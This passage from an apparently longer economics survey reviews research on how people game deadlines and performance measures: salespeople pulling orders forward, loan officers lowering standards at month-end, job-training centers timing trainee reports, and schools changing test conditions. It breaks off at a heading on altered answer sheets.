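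| Share of annual quota reached by end of November | December | January |
|---|---|---|
| 100% or more | +92 | −10 |
| 92% to 100% | +59 | −11 |
| 67% to 92% | +81 | −11 |
| 33% to 67% | +49 | −1 |
| up to 33% | +23 | −3 |
| nothing, or less than nothing | −26 | −6 |

None of the January figures is statistically distinguishable from zero. At face value, the average shortfall of 6.3 is about 10% of the average December gain of 62. Steenburgh found no shortfall around the quarterly deadlines. He concluded that the bonuses mainly made people work harder, although those with no realistic chance of earning one seemed to give up.

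He also showed that aggregate sales data can exaggerate forward selling. He first ran the test on averages for whole sales forces, accounting only for the annual deadline. Revenue rose by about 20% in December and fell by about 29% in January, so forward selling could explain the whole December rise. When he also accounted for the quarterly deadlines, the same data showed a December rise of 77% and a January fall of 31%, so forward selling could explain only 41% of the rise. The results differed because the first comparison had treated the busy months of March, June and September as ordinary ones, which overstated sales in a normal month. When he used individual records, the share that forward selling could explain fell to about 10%.

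Even so, some orders probably did move from January to December. More than half of the salespeople were account managers, who sold the company's basic machines. In January, account managers who had reached at least two-thirds of their annual quota by the end of November sold $9,000 to $16,000 less than usual, and these dips are unlikely to be chance. The dips equal between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the same people's December gains, so extra effort still accounts for most of the December rise in this group.

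Steenburgh was surprised to find so little movement, since customers replacing an old machine can often wait. Managers met salespeople regularly to discuss every prospective sale, which would make it hard to delay an order unnoticed. But managers had no reason to stop anyone from bringing orders forward, so Steenburgh thought it more likely that customers set the dates. The resellers' sales also rose sharply at the end of each quarter, perhaps because that is when customers know how much of their budget is left. A salesperson with such customers has to close the sale when the customers want to buy or lose it.

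Chung, Steenburgh and Sudhir (2013), in *Do Bonuses Enhance Sales Productivity?*, studied 348 salespeople at what appears to be the same company over the same three years, so their agreement with the earlier paper is not independent confirmation. They tested whether people who had been further ahead of quota sold more in the first month of the next quarter, as they would if they had held orders back, and found almost no relationship. But in theory, salespeople with no hope of reaching the quota will also hold orders back. Sales in the new quarter would then be high for people who had been far behind or far ahead and low for those in between, and a test for a steady increase could miss this pattern.

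The paper is more informative about how effort changes over the bonus cycle. In March, salespeople on average met the company's internal target for the month if they had reached about 25% of their quarterly quota by the end of February. The share they needed rose to about 35% in June and 45% in September. In December, they needed close to 70% of the annual quota, which is a different and larger target. Chung and colleagues' explanation is that salespeople gradually lose hope. Someone who is behind in March can still earn the annual bonus, but someone equally far behind late in the year has little reason to try.

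They then estimated a model of how much each group of salespeople dislikes effort and used it to simulate other pay plans. Without the quarterly bonuses, revenue fell by 5%, with the largest effect on the least productive salespeople. Revenue fell by 2% even in December, when the annual bonus was still available, because more people were already too far behind to earn it. The quarterly bonuses thus kept more salespeople within reach of the annual bonus, which gives some support to frequent deadlines. The current plan brought in 4% more revenue than a plain commission with the same total pay. These results are simulated, so they depend on the model being right.

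Both papers are limited because Steenburgh and his co-authors observed sales and inferred effort from them. Chung and colleagues concede that salespeople may spend the bonus months closing deals and the other months finding new customers. Sales would then peak at the deadline because the kind of work changed, without anybody working longer hours.

The office-equipment results are compatible with Larkin's because the two companies gave their salespeople very different incentives to move a deal. Under the plan that Chung and colleagues describe, the quarterly bonus was $1,500, the annual bonus was $4,000, and sales above the annual quota earned a 3% commission. Moving a $250,000 order could therefore change a salesperson's pay by several thousand dollars, compared with $55,000 under the software company's schedule. Steenburgh also had revenue data but no separate record of discounts. A salesperson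 who cuts the price of a deal to secure it in December, when it would have closed that month anyway, loses the company money without causing a dip in January revenue.

Quotas can also hold effort down. In *A Structural Model of Sales-Force Compensation Dynamics*, Misra and Nair studied 87 salespeople at an American contact lens maker over three years. The company paid commission only on sales between a floor and a ceiling. Like a quota bonus, the floor encourages salespeople to start slowly. According to Chung and colleagues, Misra and Nair concluded that the quotas reduced performance because the ceiling gave the best salespeople no reason to sell more and the company raised quotas after good results. The office-equipment company largely avoided both problems by paying extra for sales above the quota and basing new quotas on the results of whole groups.

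### Bunching without moved sales

Researchers often first suspect timing gaming when they see bunching. Kuhn and Yu (2021), in *Kinks as Goals*, found bunching even though they consider it essentially impossible for the staff they studied to shift walk-in customers' purchases from one month to another. The staff worked at 103 small menswear stores in China in 2016, in teams of two to seven people who shared a commission on their store's monthly total.

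The pay plan had three thresholds. At the monthly target, each team member received a bonus worth about 3.5% of average monthly pay, and the commission rate rose to 1.5 times its basic level. The rate rose to 1.8 times the basic level at 130% of the target and to 2 times at 160%, with no bonus at either point. Kuhn and Yu call these two points kinks.

Economic theory predicts bunching at the target but a gap at the kinks, because no team does best by stopping exactly at a kink. If another sale is not worth the trouble at the lower rate, the team should stop before the kink. If it is, the team should carry on past the kink, where the higher rate makes further sales even more worthwhile.

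To test this, Kuhn and Yu used the last day of each month, when one store might need another $900 in sales to reach a kink and another might need $300. These amounts had no special importance on other days, so Kuhn and Yu compared the spread of sales on last days with the spread on other days, adjusting for each store's normal trade and for weekends and holidays. Sales on last days bunched at the target, as expected, but also at the two kinks.

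After considering several explanations, Kuhn and Yu concluded that the teams used the kinks as goals. Team leaders promoted a threshold when it was within reach, and pay stubs labeled the four ranges "Standard", "Good", "Excellent" and "Superb". The staff behaved as if reaching a kink brought a reward of its own, much as the software salespeople did with the gold star. They could sell more by working harder, since they had to fetch most clothes from storage and customers cared about fit and quick service.

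Someone who saw only the monthly totals, which bunched at 130% of target, might well have accused the teams of moving sales between months. Bunching is good evidence that people care about a threshold, but it doesn't show how they reached it.

*Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2013) used a much larger set of records, from 244 firms that subscribed to an online service for calculating sales pay. Among both salespeople and their managers, nearly four times as many beat their quota by up to 5% as missed it by up to 5%. The same caution applies here, because the pattern could result from moved orders, last-minute effort, pride or a quota that somebody adjusted partway through.

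### Managers who keep weak staff until the year ends

Benson's main test concerns the managers. A sales manager's quota usually counts the whole team's sales, and managers can dismiss salespeople and adjust their individual quotas. A manager who is slightly short of quota in November might have a weak salesperson with a few deals that could close by the end of the year. Dismissing the salesperson now could delay or lose those deals. Lowering the salesperson's quota could make a bonus attainable again and give the salesperson a reason to close the deals. By keeping the salesperson or lowering the quota, the manager gains sales this year, perhaps at the expense of next year's.

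A manager may also have good reasons for patience, such as knowing that a salesperson has been unlucky. To separate these reasons from the manager's self-interest, Benson looked at what the rest of the team had sold. A weak salesperson's deals affect the manager's bonus only when the others have sold enough to put the manager's quota within reach but not enough to ensure it. Across 7,492 managers and 61,092 subordinates, Benson estimated that managers' interest in their own quotas explained 13% to 15% of quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers.

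Colleagues often share a market, so strong sales by the rest of the team may be a legitimate reason to expect a weak salesperson to recover. But that reason should strengthen steadily as the others sell more, whereas the manager's personal interest disappears once the quota is safe. The estimate still depends on a formal model of managers' decisions, and it attributes at least 85% of those decisions to other causes. The behavior is costly gaming in Courty and Marschke's terms, because a weak salesperson takes up a territory and sales leads that a better recruit could have had.

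### Loans made at the end of the month

Loans allow a test that most sales don't, because bad loans eventually default. If loan officers only change the date on which they approve a loan, the chance of default should stay the same, but if they lower their standards to reach a target, it should rise.

*Target setting and Allocative Inefficiency in Lending* (Cao, Fisman and colleagues, 2018) examined lending at two large Chinese banks, including more than 300,000 business loans that one of them made from 1998 to 2010. A branch was 65% more likely to make a loan on one of the last five days of the month than on a day in the middle, and the loans were about 15% larger, so daily lending was about 95% higher overall. In the first five days of the month, the chance of a loan was about 25% lower than in the middle. This drop could offset only part of the month-end rise, so most of the rise seems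 to have been additional lending.

The late loans were also 2.1 percentage points, or about 16%, more likely to turn bad in later years. The branches would have made many of these loans anyway, so the additional ones were probably worse than this average suggests. Cao and colleagues roughly estimate that the additional loans were 26% more likely to turn bad.

They explain the pattern with a simple model, in which a loan officer receives one application in each half of the month and must make at least one loan. Each applicant's chance of repaying is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the officer can see it. Let R be 1 plus the interest rate. Without a quota, the officer lends if the chance of repayment is at least 1/R. With the quota, the cutoff in the first half of the month becomes

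p* = (1/R)(1 − 1/(2R))

and an officer who has still made no loan by the second half must accept anyone. At 10% interest, the normal cutoff is a 91% chance of repayment. The quota lowers it to about 50% in the first half of the month and then to zero if the first applicant fell short. Nobody in the model is careless or short-sighted. The officer takes a reasonable gamble that a better applicant will come along, and sometimes loses. Because the quota lowers standards early in the month as well, comparing late loans with earlier ones understates the damage.

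Cao and colleagues did not see the branches' monthly targets and relied on the Chinese financial press for information about them. They did obtain one evaluation formula for branch managers, in which lending volume counted for 32% of the total score and the bad-loan rate for only 6%.

Regulation is another possible cause. The banking regulator capped lending at 75% of deposits and checked the ratio only at the end of the month. A new loan sits in the borrower's account at first and counts as a deposit, so a bank close to the cap could improve its ratio by lending late. But one of the two banks never exceeded 70%, and a bank that only wanted to improve its month-end ratio would not need to choose worse borrowers. It's harder to rule out that firms in urgent need of cash at the end of the month are riskier customers, whatever the branch's targets.

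Evidence from the United States shows the mechanism more directly. Tzioumis and Gee (2013), in *Nonlinear incentives and mortgage officers’ decisions*, used daily records from a commercial bank that set its mortgage officers a minimum monthly quota. The officers' output rose greatly toward the end of the month, partly because they processed applications faster and partly because they approved some marginal ones. Mortgages from the last working day of the month were more likely to become delinquent. Faster processing may have helped borrowers, so the rise probably reflected both useful effort and lower standards. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, likewise found that poor loans were more common at the end of the month among officers whose bank had begun to pay them by volume.

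Loan officers' behavior under pressure seems to depend on what their bonus plan measures. Behr, Drexler and colleagues (2020) studied an international bank whose bonus rewarded volume but penalized poor performance. Officers at risk of losing the bonus put more effort into finding new borrowers and monitoring existing ones, especially toward the end of the month.

A deadline can even improve decisions. Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026), in *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, found that American lenders complete about half of all mortgages in the last week of the month, although applications arrive evenly. At the start of the month, lenders approved Black applicants 2.4 percentage points less often than differences in their applications could explain. This gap fell to about zero by the end of the month. The loans that Black borrowers received in the last week were relatively less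 likely to default, which suggests that officers did not close the gap by accepting worse risks.

Giacoletti and colleagues did not have the officers' contracts, but the gap narrowed by 3 to 3.3 points among officers who had lent relatively little in previous months. Those officers had more reason to fear for their jobs. Black applicants also reported more problems with paperwork, property valuations and credit errors, so their applications took more work. An officer who needs one more loan before the month ends has a reason to do that work.

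Borrowers have a reason to close late in the month, since they then pay less interest in advance. Those who would save more were more likely to close late, but Black applicants did not respond more strongly to the savings than others. The gap also narrowed for refinancing, where borrowers don't have to time a move to the end of a lease. Giacoletti and colleagues estimate that borrowers' preferences explain less than half of the narrowing, and probably closer to a quarter. If that is right, the costly mistakes in this market came early in the month, when lenders turned away applicants who would have repaid.

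## When job-training centers reported their trainees

Staff at American job-training centers in the 1980s could raise their score just by choosing the day on which they closed a trainee's file, whereas salespeople and loan officers need a customer before they can count a deal. The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982, or JTPA, funded training for poor adults and young people at more than 620 local centers. The centers offered services such as classes for future nursing assistants or security guards, on-the-job training, basic schooling, and help with looking for work (Courty and Marschke 2003, in *Making Government Accountable*). They had a lot of freedom over whom to admit and how to train them.

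The act's goal was to increase trainees' employment and earnings and to reduce their dependence on welfare. *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* quotes its wording, which counted only changes "resulting from the participation in the program". An experiment that estimated those changes for 16 centers took seven years and cost over $21 million. The Department of Labor needed a score for every center every year, so it used simpler measures. The most important was the share of trainees who had a job on the day the center officially ended their participation, which the program called "termination", so a trainee who arrived with a job and left with the same one counted as a success.

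### What a center could win

The program year ran from July 1 to June 30. A center's employment rate for the year was the share of trainees it terminated from the program who had a job at termination. The count restarted each July 1. Only the rate mattered, so a center that placed 65 of 100 trainees scored better than one that placed 600 of 1,000, and each trainee terminated without a job lowered the center's score.

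A center that met its performance standard could receive an award. *The JTPA Incentive System* (Courty and Marschke, 2011) explains how the department set these standards. For adults in 1987, it started from a national figure of 62.4%, which about three-quarters of centers had exceeded over the previous two years. It then adjusted that figure for local conditions and for the kinds of people a center enrolled. For example, if local unemployment was one point higher, the standard was about 0.6 points lower.

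Awards in 1987 averaged 7% of a center's training budget, and the largest came to 57%. Centers had to spend at least 70% of the award money on training, and only 3 of 30 administrators in a survey from the period reported using any of it for staff bonuses. Most staff therefore had little cash to gain. Courty and Marschke suggest that centers wanted bigger budgets to provide more training, and that managers cared about the score because it was one of the few precise measures of their work that superiors, critics and the local mayor could see.

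Each state wrote its own award formula. Georgia paid the whole award for meeting the standards and nothing extra for exceeding them. In Illinois in 1987, the award kept growing until a center was 40% above the standard. Indiana paid nothing unless a center met all of its standards, which also covered wages, costs and young trainees.

### Picking the day

Job training has no clear end date, because a trainee may finish a course, fail to find work and come back for another course or for help with applications. The department therefore let staff decide when a case was over. Centers under the previous program had kept some cases open for years, so the department required them to terminate the enrollment of anyone who had received no services for 90 days. Within that window, staff could choose the date.

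Suppose three trainees finish a course on March 1. The first already has a job. The center should report her that day, because waiting can only hurt its score. About a quarter of the trainees who had a job at termination no longer had the same job three months later. The second is unemployed on March 1 but starts work on April 10. The center should report him that day, before he can lose the job. The third never finds work. She counts as a failure whenever the center reports her, so it loses nothing by waiting until day 90, May 30, in case she finds a job.

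Courty and Marschke found that, on average, centers did this. In their chapter of the volume by Heckman and colleagues, they report that choosing the reporting day raised the employment rate from 47.0% on the last day of training to 58.3%.

The jobs behind those 11.3 points were real. Some of the difference would also remain if centers had to use a fixed date a few weeks after training, since a trainee who finishes a course on Friday and starts work two weeks later is unemployed on the last day of training. But choosing the date for each trainee lets a center count people who find jobs and ignore people who lose them. Suppose 47 of 100 trainees have jobs on the last day. Over the next 90 days, 11 of the others find work, and 10 of these 58 people lose their jobs. A count on the last day gives 47%, and a count on day 90 gives 48%. A center that picks the best day for each person reports 58%,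 although all 58 may never have been working on the same day.

A center that didn't time its reports this way would have been at a disadvantage, because the department recalculated its standards every two years from the centers' recent scores, including whatever timing had added to them. If most centers gained about 11 points this way, a center that reported everyone on the last day of training had to meet a standard raised by the other centers' timing. The recalculation also corrected part of the inflation without anyone having to detect it.

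The choice was less simple for trainees who already had jobs, because the department also scored centers on the average wage at termination. A center might delay reporting a trainee with a badly paid job if she was likely to find a better one soon, at the risk that she would lose the first. Courty and Marschke looked at trainees who had a job when training ended and moved to a new employer within the 90 days. If the new job paid less, the center was more likely to have reported the trainee while she still held the old one. Staff could not change the date after a pay cut, so they seem to have known a lot about their trainees' prospects.

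Much of this could be innocent. The department had created the window to give programs "some latitude in securing jobs for their customers". Staff who cared only about finding work for their trainees would also keep unemployed trainees enrolled and end each person's enrollment when they started a job, but would have less reason to change this practice at the end of June.

### The unemployed on June 30

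Because centers waited up to 90 days to report trainees, they usually reached the end of the program year with some who had finished training in the spring and had not found work. A center could report them on June 30 as failures for the old year, or wait and perhaps report them as failures for the new one.

Suppose the standard is 64%, and the center has reported 100 trainees so far and has 10 unemployed ones not yet reported. If 66 of the 100 had jobs, reporting all 10 would lower the rate to 60% and lose the award. The center can report three and still meet the standard, with 66 out of 103, or 64.1%. A fourth would lower the rate to 63.5%, so it holds back the other seven. If 75 had jobs, it can report all 10 and still finish at 68.2%. If only 60 had jobs, it has already missed the standard, so it also reports all 10, because lowering this year's rate further carries no penalty and keeps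 them out of next year's.

Between those extremes, the number to report is

n₁ = Nₑ/S − N

rounded down, where Nₑ is the number of people the center has reported with a job, N is the number it has reported in all, and S is the standard. With 66 successes, this gives 66/0.64 − 100, or 3.1.

| Reported with a job, out of 100 | Unemployed reported on June 30 | Held over | Final rate |
|---|---|---|---|
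| 60 | 10 | 0 | 54.5% |
| 64 | 0 | 10 | 64.0% |
| 66 | 3 | 7 | 64.1% |
| 70 | 9 | 1 | 64.2% |
| 75 | 10 | 0 | 68.2% |

The first row shows the same "bath" that Healy's executives took when no bonus was possible. The last row also makes sense, because trainees held over without jobs make the next year's target harder to meet. If the center in the third row finds no work for its seven and reports 100 other trainees next year, it will need jobs for 69 of those 100 instead of 64. A center that can report its jobless trainees this year and still meet its target should therefore do so.

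Real centers had reasons to report differently than the table shows. In Illinois, a center with 75 successes would have lost some of this year's award by reporting all 10, and would have had to weigh that loss against next year's award. A center in Indiana that was going to miss its cost standard had no award to protect, however high its employment rate.

Even so, Courty and Marschke found the predicted pattern. Centers kept unemployed trainees on their books longer than employed ones. They reported unemployed trainees sooner when the training had ended in the last three months of the program year than when it had ended in the first nine. For training that ended in those last three months, centers far above or far below their employment standard reported unemployed trainees sooner than centers close to it.

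Staff trying to help trainees might have produced the first of these results, and an office tidying its files before the annual report might have produced the second. The last is much harder to explain innocently. Successful and unsuccessful centers both closed the cases of unemployed trainees early. A shortage of local jobs could explain this at the unsuccessful centers, but a center in a booming town should have waited longer. A trainee's need for help in June doesn't depend on whether the office already has 66 successes or 75. The pattern also suggests that managers were involved, since somebody had to know the center's running total.

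*Dynamics of Performance Measurement Systems in JTPA*, by Martínez-Moyano and Marschke, uses a computer model that includes the year-end rule and has about 250 people a month entering training. The simulated terminations resembled the pattern in real records that Courty and Marschke published in 1997. This shows that the rule can produce such a pattern, but it adds little evidence that staff followed the rule.

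### Whether the timing harmed trainees

In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Marschke and Courty (2002) concluded that choosing when to report trainees was more than accounting manipulation, because it also took resources away from training.

They could ask this because of the National JTPA Study, the expensive experiment at 16 centers. Researchers randomly assigned accepted applicants either to a group that could enroll or to a control group that the centers had to turn away for 18 months. The two groups were alike at the start, so the difference in their later earnings estimates how much the program raised earnings. Economists call this difference the earnings impact, and it is close to the goal Congress had set.

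Earnings impacts were lower at the centers that did more timing. Courty and Marschke explain this by arguing that a caseworker who keeps checking on every unemployed trainee, to report each one at the best moment, has less time for training. This is plausible, but the correlation only weakly supports it. The random draw makes the comparison between trainees and controls fair, but nobody randomly chose which centers would time their reports. A badly run center might both train people poorly and worry more about its score. The causation could also run the other way, because a center whose courses don't lead to jobs has more unemployed trainees whose reporting dates it can manage, and more need to do so. A weak local economy could have the same effect. These explanations are very hard to separate with only 16 centers.

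Centers were also more likely to cut training short suddenly in June. Suppose a center has 63 successes out of 100, and three more trainees are in the middle of a course but could start work now. If the center ends their training and reports them before July, it has 66 successes out of 103 and wins the award, but the trainees lose the rest of the course. The June pattern is closer to direct evidence of harm because it concerns the training itself. However, classes that follow the school calendar also end in June. Comparing centers close to their standard with centers far from it would help separate the two explanations, as it did with the reporting dates.

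Finally, people who received training in June gained less from the program. Courty and Marschke take this as a sign that staff put less time and effort into training toward the end of the program year. Every center goes through June, so differences between good and bad centers are less of a problem for this comparison. But people in training in June may differ from those who train in the winter, and the experiment does not fully solve that. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011) explain in *Do Short-Run Performance Measures Predict Long-Run Impacts?* that experimental data identify average impacts only for groups defined by characteristics that the program could not have affected, such as schooling before the application. Still being in training in June is not such a characteristic, because it depended partly on the center.

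These three results have different weaknesses and all suggest that the timing harmed trainees, so it probably did to some extent. The evidence for this harm is still much weaker than the evidence that centers chose their dates strategically, which rests on more specific predictions with fewer rival explanations.

Courty and Marschke, in *A General Test of Gaming*, propose a way to detect gaming without observing it directly. Their test compares how closely a performance measure correlates with an organization's true goal before and after the organization starts using the measure. If the correlation falls, people have probably found ways to raise the measure that do little for the goal. Courty and Marschke found evidence consistent with gaming in data from a public organization.

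### Short-run scores and long-run gains

Even if centers had not timed their reports, the employment rate might have been a poor guide to what JTPA achieved. In one hypothetical group, 80% of trainees have a job after training, but 78% would have had one anyway. In another, 50% have a job, but only 35% would have had one without the program. The center scores much better on the first group, although the program raised employment by 2 percentage points there and by 15 in the second.

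Heckman and colleagues used the National JTPA Study to test whether the scores and the gains were correlated. An experiment shows the average impact on a group, not on any one person, so they sorted adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as education, race, age, recent employment and welfare receipt. For each group, they calculated the average score on JTPA's short-run measures and the program's impact over the following 18 and 30 months.

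If the measures had been good, groups with higher scores would have gained more. The table, calculated from their estimates, shows how much the earnings impact differed for groups whose employment rate at termination was 10 percentage points higher.

| | Over 18 months | Over 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| Women | −$12 | −$207 |
| Men | +$254 | +$367 |

None of these differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. Among women, the employment rate explained less than 1% of the variation in earnings impacts over either period. Among men, it explained about 8% over 18 months and 1% over 30 months. The wage measure looks worse for women, since each extra dollar of hourly pay at termination was associated with an earnings impact $578 smaller over 18 months, though this estimate also falls just short of significance. Measures taken three months after termination usually had an even weaker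 relationship with the program's impact than those taken at termination.

Staff's strategic choice of dates is unlikely to be the main reason for these results. Heckman and colleagues reconstructed the measures from surveys and counted any job a trainee held within 30 days before or after the termination date, so the exact day staff picked mattered less than it did for the official score.

Sampling error is a more serious concern, because the estimated impacts for many groups are very imprecise. For women who had not completed tenth grade, for example, the estimate over 30 months is a loss of $2,228, with a standard error of $2,577. When the estimated gains are this uncertain, even an excellent measure would explain only part of their variation between groups. The estimates are therefore better evidence that officials had no good reason to rely on these scores than that the true relationship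 is zero.

Heckman and colleagues also used a second method, which assumes that each person would have the same earnings rank with or without the program. On this assumption, the lowest fifth of women gained nothing, because they had no earnings in either case. Women from the 20th to the 90th percentile gained a fairly constant $800 or so over 18 months. Choosing applicants likely to earn more would therefore have made little difference to the program's benefits over most of the earnings range.

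Heckman and colleagues reviewed six similar studies of employment and training programs. Four reached much the same conclusion, and two had mixed results. The most favorable results came from a program that trained welfare recipients only as home health aides. That program's trainees and training were fairly uniform, whereas JTPA offered many services to very different people.

Thirty months is also a fairly short time over which to judge a program meant to improve people's working lives. GAO, the audit office of Congress, followed up the National JTPA Study and found some positive effects in the years just after training, but no significant effect on earnings or employment after five years.

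If the employment rate was already a poor guide to which centers were helping people, adding 11 points to it probably destroyed little information. It may still have sent award money to the wrong centers, and any time caseworkers spent managing dates was lost.

The comparison between groups shows which trainees gained most, and so whether the scores gave centers a reason to admit those who would benefit most, but it could miss another effect of the standards. Having a standard to meet may have made staff work harder for everyone they admitted, which could have raised gains in all 43 groups without strengthening the weak relationship between scores and gains.

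## How schools changed the conditions of tests

Unlike training centers, which could choose the day they reported a trainee, schools can't choose the day of a state exam. But a school or its district can influence what pupils eat that day, which pupils are present, how many weeks of lessons come before the test and, if staff are dishonest, what the answer sheets show.

In the 1990s, many American states began to attach rewards and penalties to test scores, which gave schools a reason to change the conditions of tests. In Virginia, for example, a school faced sanctions if fewer than 70% of its pupils passed. If 63 of a school's 100 pupils would pass, the school can reach 70% by teaching seven more pupils enough to pass. It can also reach 70% if ten of the pupils who would fail stay at home, since 63 out of 90 is 70%.

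The best test of harm is whether pupils still know more some time later, or on another test that earns the school nothing.

### Bigger lunches on test days

Some Virginia districts appear to have served more calories on test days. Figlio and Winicki (2002), in *Food for Thought*, obtained the daily elementary school menus of 23 randomly sampled districts from which the US Department of Agriculture had requested details in spring 2000. Fifth graders took the state tests over three days in early March. Seven of the districts had at least one school facing sanctions.

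Districts could plausibly try to raise scores by serving more calories on test days. Experiments had found that glucose improves mental performance for a short time. Federal rules let districts meet nutrition standards over a week instead of at every meal, so a district could move calories from one day to another. Subsidized lunches also reach many of the poorer pupils, who are more likely to be near or below the pass mark.

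| Average calories per lunch | Week before | Test days | Week after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Districts with a school facing sanctions | 761 | 863 | 745 |
| Other districts | 835 | 793 | 834 |

After allowing for each district's usual menus, Figlio and Winicki estimated that the test-day change in lunch calories was 140 calories higher in the districts facing sanctions than in the others. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. However, 47 of the 140 calories come from a drop in the other districts, which had no obvious reason to serve less. Lunches in the districts facing sanctions rose by about 93 calories, and lunches in the sample routinely varied by more than that from day to day.

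Because the comparison covers only seven such districts and three test days, the main worry is that the difference in menus arose by chance. Figlio and Winicki repeated the comparison for six other weeks in February and March, as if the tests had taken place then. The largest gap was 60 calories, and none was statistically significant. The estimate for the actual test days stayed between 121 and 158 calories when any one district was left out.

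Schools might also have served treats to cheer up nervous children. But pizza, cheeseburgers and tacos, which one district named as its pupils' favorites, were served on 35% of test days and 34% of other days. This is evidence against the explanation but doesn't rule it out, because schools could have added a dessert to any meal.

The link between calories and test results is only suggestive. Among districts facing sanctions, each additional 100 calories on test days went with a math pass rate about 11 points higher than the previous year's results would predict. The difference was about 6 points for English and for history, and 2 or less for science and writing. Only the math result is clearly distinguishable from zero. Eleven points also seems like a lot for 100 calories, especially since lunch comes too late to help with a morning test. A district that planned its menus around the exam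 probably prepared in other ways too.

Any gain from the extra calories would have been very brief, so if districts added them on purpose, they were clearly manipulating test conditions. A few larger lunches probably did the pupils little harm, but the state would have credited the schools with teaching that had not happened.

### Keeping weak pupils out of the test

Suspending a pupil does more harm, because the pupil misses lessons as well as the test. Figlio studied suspensions in Florida by comparing pairs of pupils whom a school had suspended over the same incident. A simple count of suspensions would prove little, because weak pupils may misbehave more often. Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) reports that the data covered 41,803 incidents at 504 schools over four years, and that the two pupils' punishments differed in length in 60%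 of the incidents.

Schools punished the weaker pupil more harshly all year, but the gap grew substantially around the tests. The length of a suspension matters because schools offer make-up dates. The University of Florida's *Schools suspend poor students to raise test scores, study shows* (2006) explains that a pupil on a long suspension is more likely to miss those too.

This comparison addresses the most obvious objections, because both pupils took part in the same incident and a general prejudice against weak pupils would not get stronger in the weeks of the exam. One innocent explanation remains, which is that a principal may worry that the weaker pupil is more likely to disrupt the exam for everyone else.

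Florida's education department replied that the tactic would no longer work, because since 2002 the state had rewarded schools for improvement instead of overall performance. That changes the incentive, but a school judged on improvement still gains by excluding the pupils it expects to improve least. These may not be the lowest scorers, who often have the most room to improve.

An exemption can remove a pupil's scores for years, while a suspension removes the pupil only for days. Figlio and Winicki cite 2002 work by Cullen and Reback, by Figlio and Getzler, and by Jacob, which indicates that schools under pressure gave disability classifications to pupils who might fail, whose scores then did not count. The innocent explanation is quite strong. A school that starts to worry about its weakest pupils may look at them more closely and discover real disabilities, and those pupils may then get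 help they should have had earlier. Distinguishing this from gaming requires knowing what happened to the pupils afterward.

*Accountability Texas-style* (Cloaking Inequity, 2012) reports that Texas elementary schools disproportionately excluded low achievers from the state test through special education exemptions, language exemptions and missing scores. The schools' gains on that test did not appear on the Stanford Achievement Test, which carried low stakes. Excluding low achievers could explain the difference, but so could teaching that concentrated on the state test's content. In high schools, the number of pupils who repeated ninth grade or disappeared from school rose sharply.

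Education Next's *When Does Accountability Work?* follows Texas pupils into adulthood and finds opposite effects at two thresholds in the same program. Pupils at schools in danger of falling below the minimum standard made long-term gains. Higher-performing schools trying to earn a favorable rating seem to have responded mainly by exempting their low scorers, and these pupils later earned less and were less likely to have finished college.

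College completion and earnings are good measures of harm because schools can't manipulate them. It is less clear whether the exemption itself hurt these pupils, since teachers may have paid less attention to children whose scores no longer counted. The results suggest that pressure on schools can help pupils at one threshold and harm them at another. This may be because a school with many failing pupils can't plausibly exempt them all and has to teach some of them, while a strong school may need to exempt only a few.

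### Starting the school year earlier

In the 1990s, many districts began opening in mid-August. Among 47 large Texas districts, the usual first day of school moved from about one week before Labor Day in 1990 to about three weeks before it in 1999, and some opened up to five weeks before. The school year stayed the same length, so it also ended earlier.

Sims (2004), in *Unintended Consequences of Education and Housing Reform Incentives*, tested whether districts started school earlier to fit in more lessons before the state tests. He used years of Wisconsin records on when each of the state's 426 districts started school. Low scores predicted an earlier start. Two years after a district's fourth graders scored five percentile points lower in math, school began about 0.4 days earlier. The two-year delay makes sense because test results arrived in June, after districts had set the next year's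 calendar.

The effect is small. Higher scores in the year just before also predicted an earlier start, which is puzzling because districts had not seen those scores when they chose the date. Sims suggests, plausibly, that scores tend to recover after a bad year and that a district alarmed by poor results makes several changes at once. If the second explanation is true, an early start is partly a sign of other efforts to raise scores, so a simple comparison of early and late starters would not isolate the effect of the calendar.

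A change in Wisconsin law helped with that problem. The state already barred schools from opening before September 1, but a district could avoid the rule by holding a public hearing and passing a resolution. The state abolished this exception in 2001, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *School Start Date Information*. The tourism industry had pushed for the September start, as NCTE's *voices grow to repeal wisconsin school start date* recounts, so low test scores were not the reason for it. Districts that had been opening in mid-August had to start about two weeks later, while others barely had to change their dates.

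Sims estimated from year-to-year changes in districts' scores that an extra week of school before the test raised fourth graders' math scores by about 0.07 standard deviations. The estimate was larger but less precise when he used only the years just before and after the law changed. He found no clear effect on reading or language. For comparison, he cites estimates that cutting a class by eight pupils raises scores by about 0.3 standard deviations, an effect that would take four or five extra weeks of school to match.

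The state also moved its test from March to November in the same school year that the new start date took effect. This cut the number of school days before the test from more than 110 to about 45. Sims had to assume that losing a day to the earlier test affected scores as much as losing a day to the later start.

Snow closures provide separate evidence on whether school days before a test affect scores. Schools that close for snow make up the lost days in early summer, after the tests. Education Next's *Time for School?* reports that in Maryland and Colorado, fewer pupils passed math tests after snowier winters. Schools don't control how much it snows, so this is good evidence that lessons before a test raise scores more than lessons after it.

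It is harder to say whether starting the school year early is gaming. Pupils who have had an extra week of math before the test do know more math that day, and nobody has been deceived. But by the end of the year they have had no more lessons than they would have had otherwise. The district has moved a week of teaching from after the test to before it, much as a salesperson pulls an April order into March. If the aim is to outscore other districts, this fits the definition of timing gaming. Once every district starts early, families have lost part of their August vacation and no district has an advantage.

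Starting the school year earlier could do lasting good if classes do little serious work after the test, because a week moved from after the test to before it would then be spent on real learning. Sims did not measure what pupils knew at the end of the year, so it is unclear whether an early start increased total learning. He proposes holding the test at the end of the year, which would remove the advantage of starting early and might lead schools to use the final weeks better.

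Starting school earlier may have reduced learning for some children. Wisconsin also gave third graders a reading test every spring. Starting five days earlier raised the share of pupils in the top category by about 1 percentage point, but it lowered the pass rate by 0.6 points, when only about 4% of pupils normally failed. Attendance also fell. If all the additional absences came on the early days, attendance on those days was about 4 points lower than on a normal day. Sims tentatively suggests that weaker pupils were more likely to miss school in August and then fell behind.

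### Changed answer sheets

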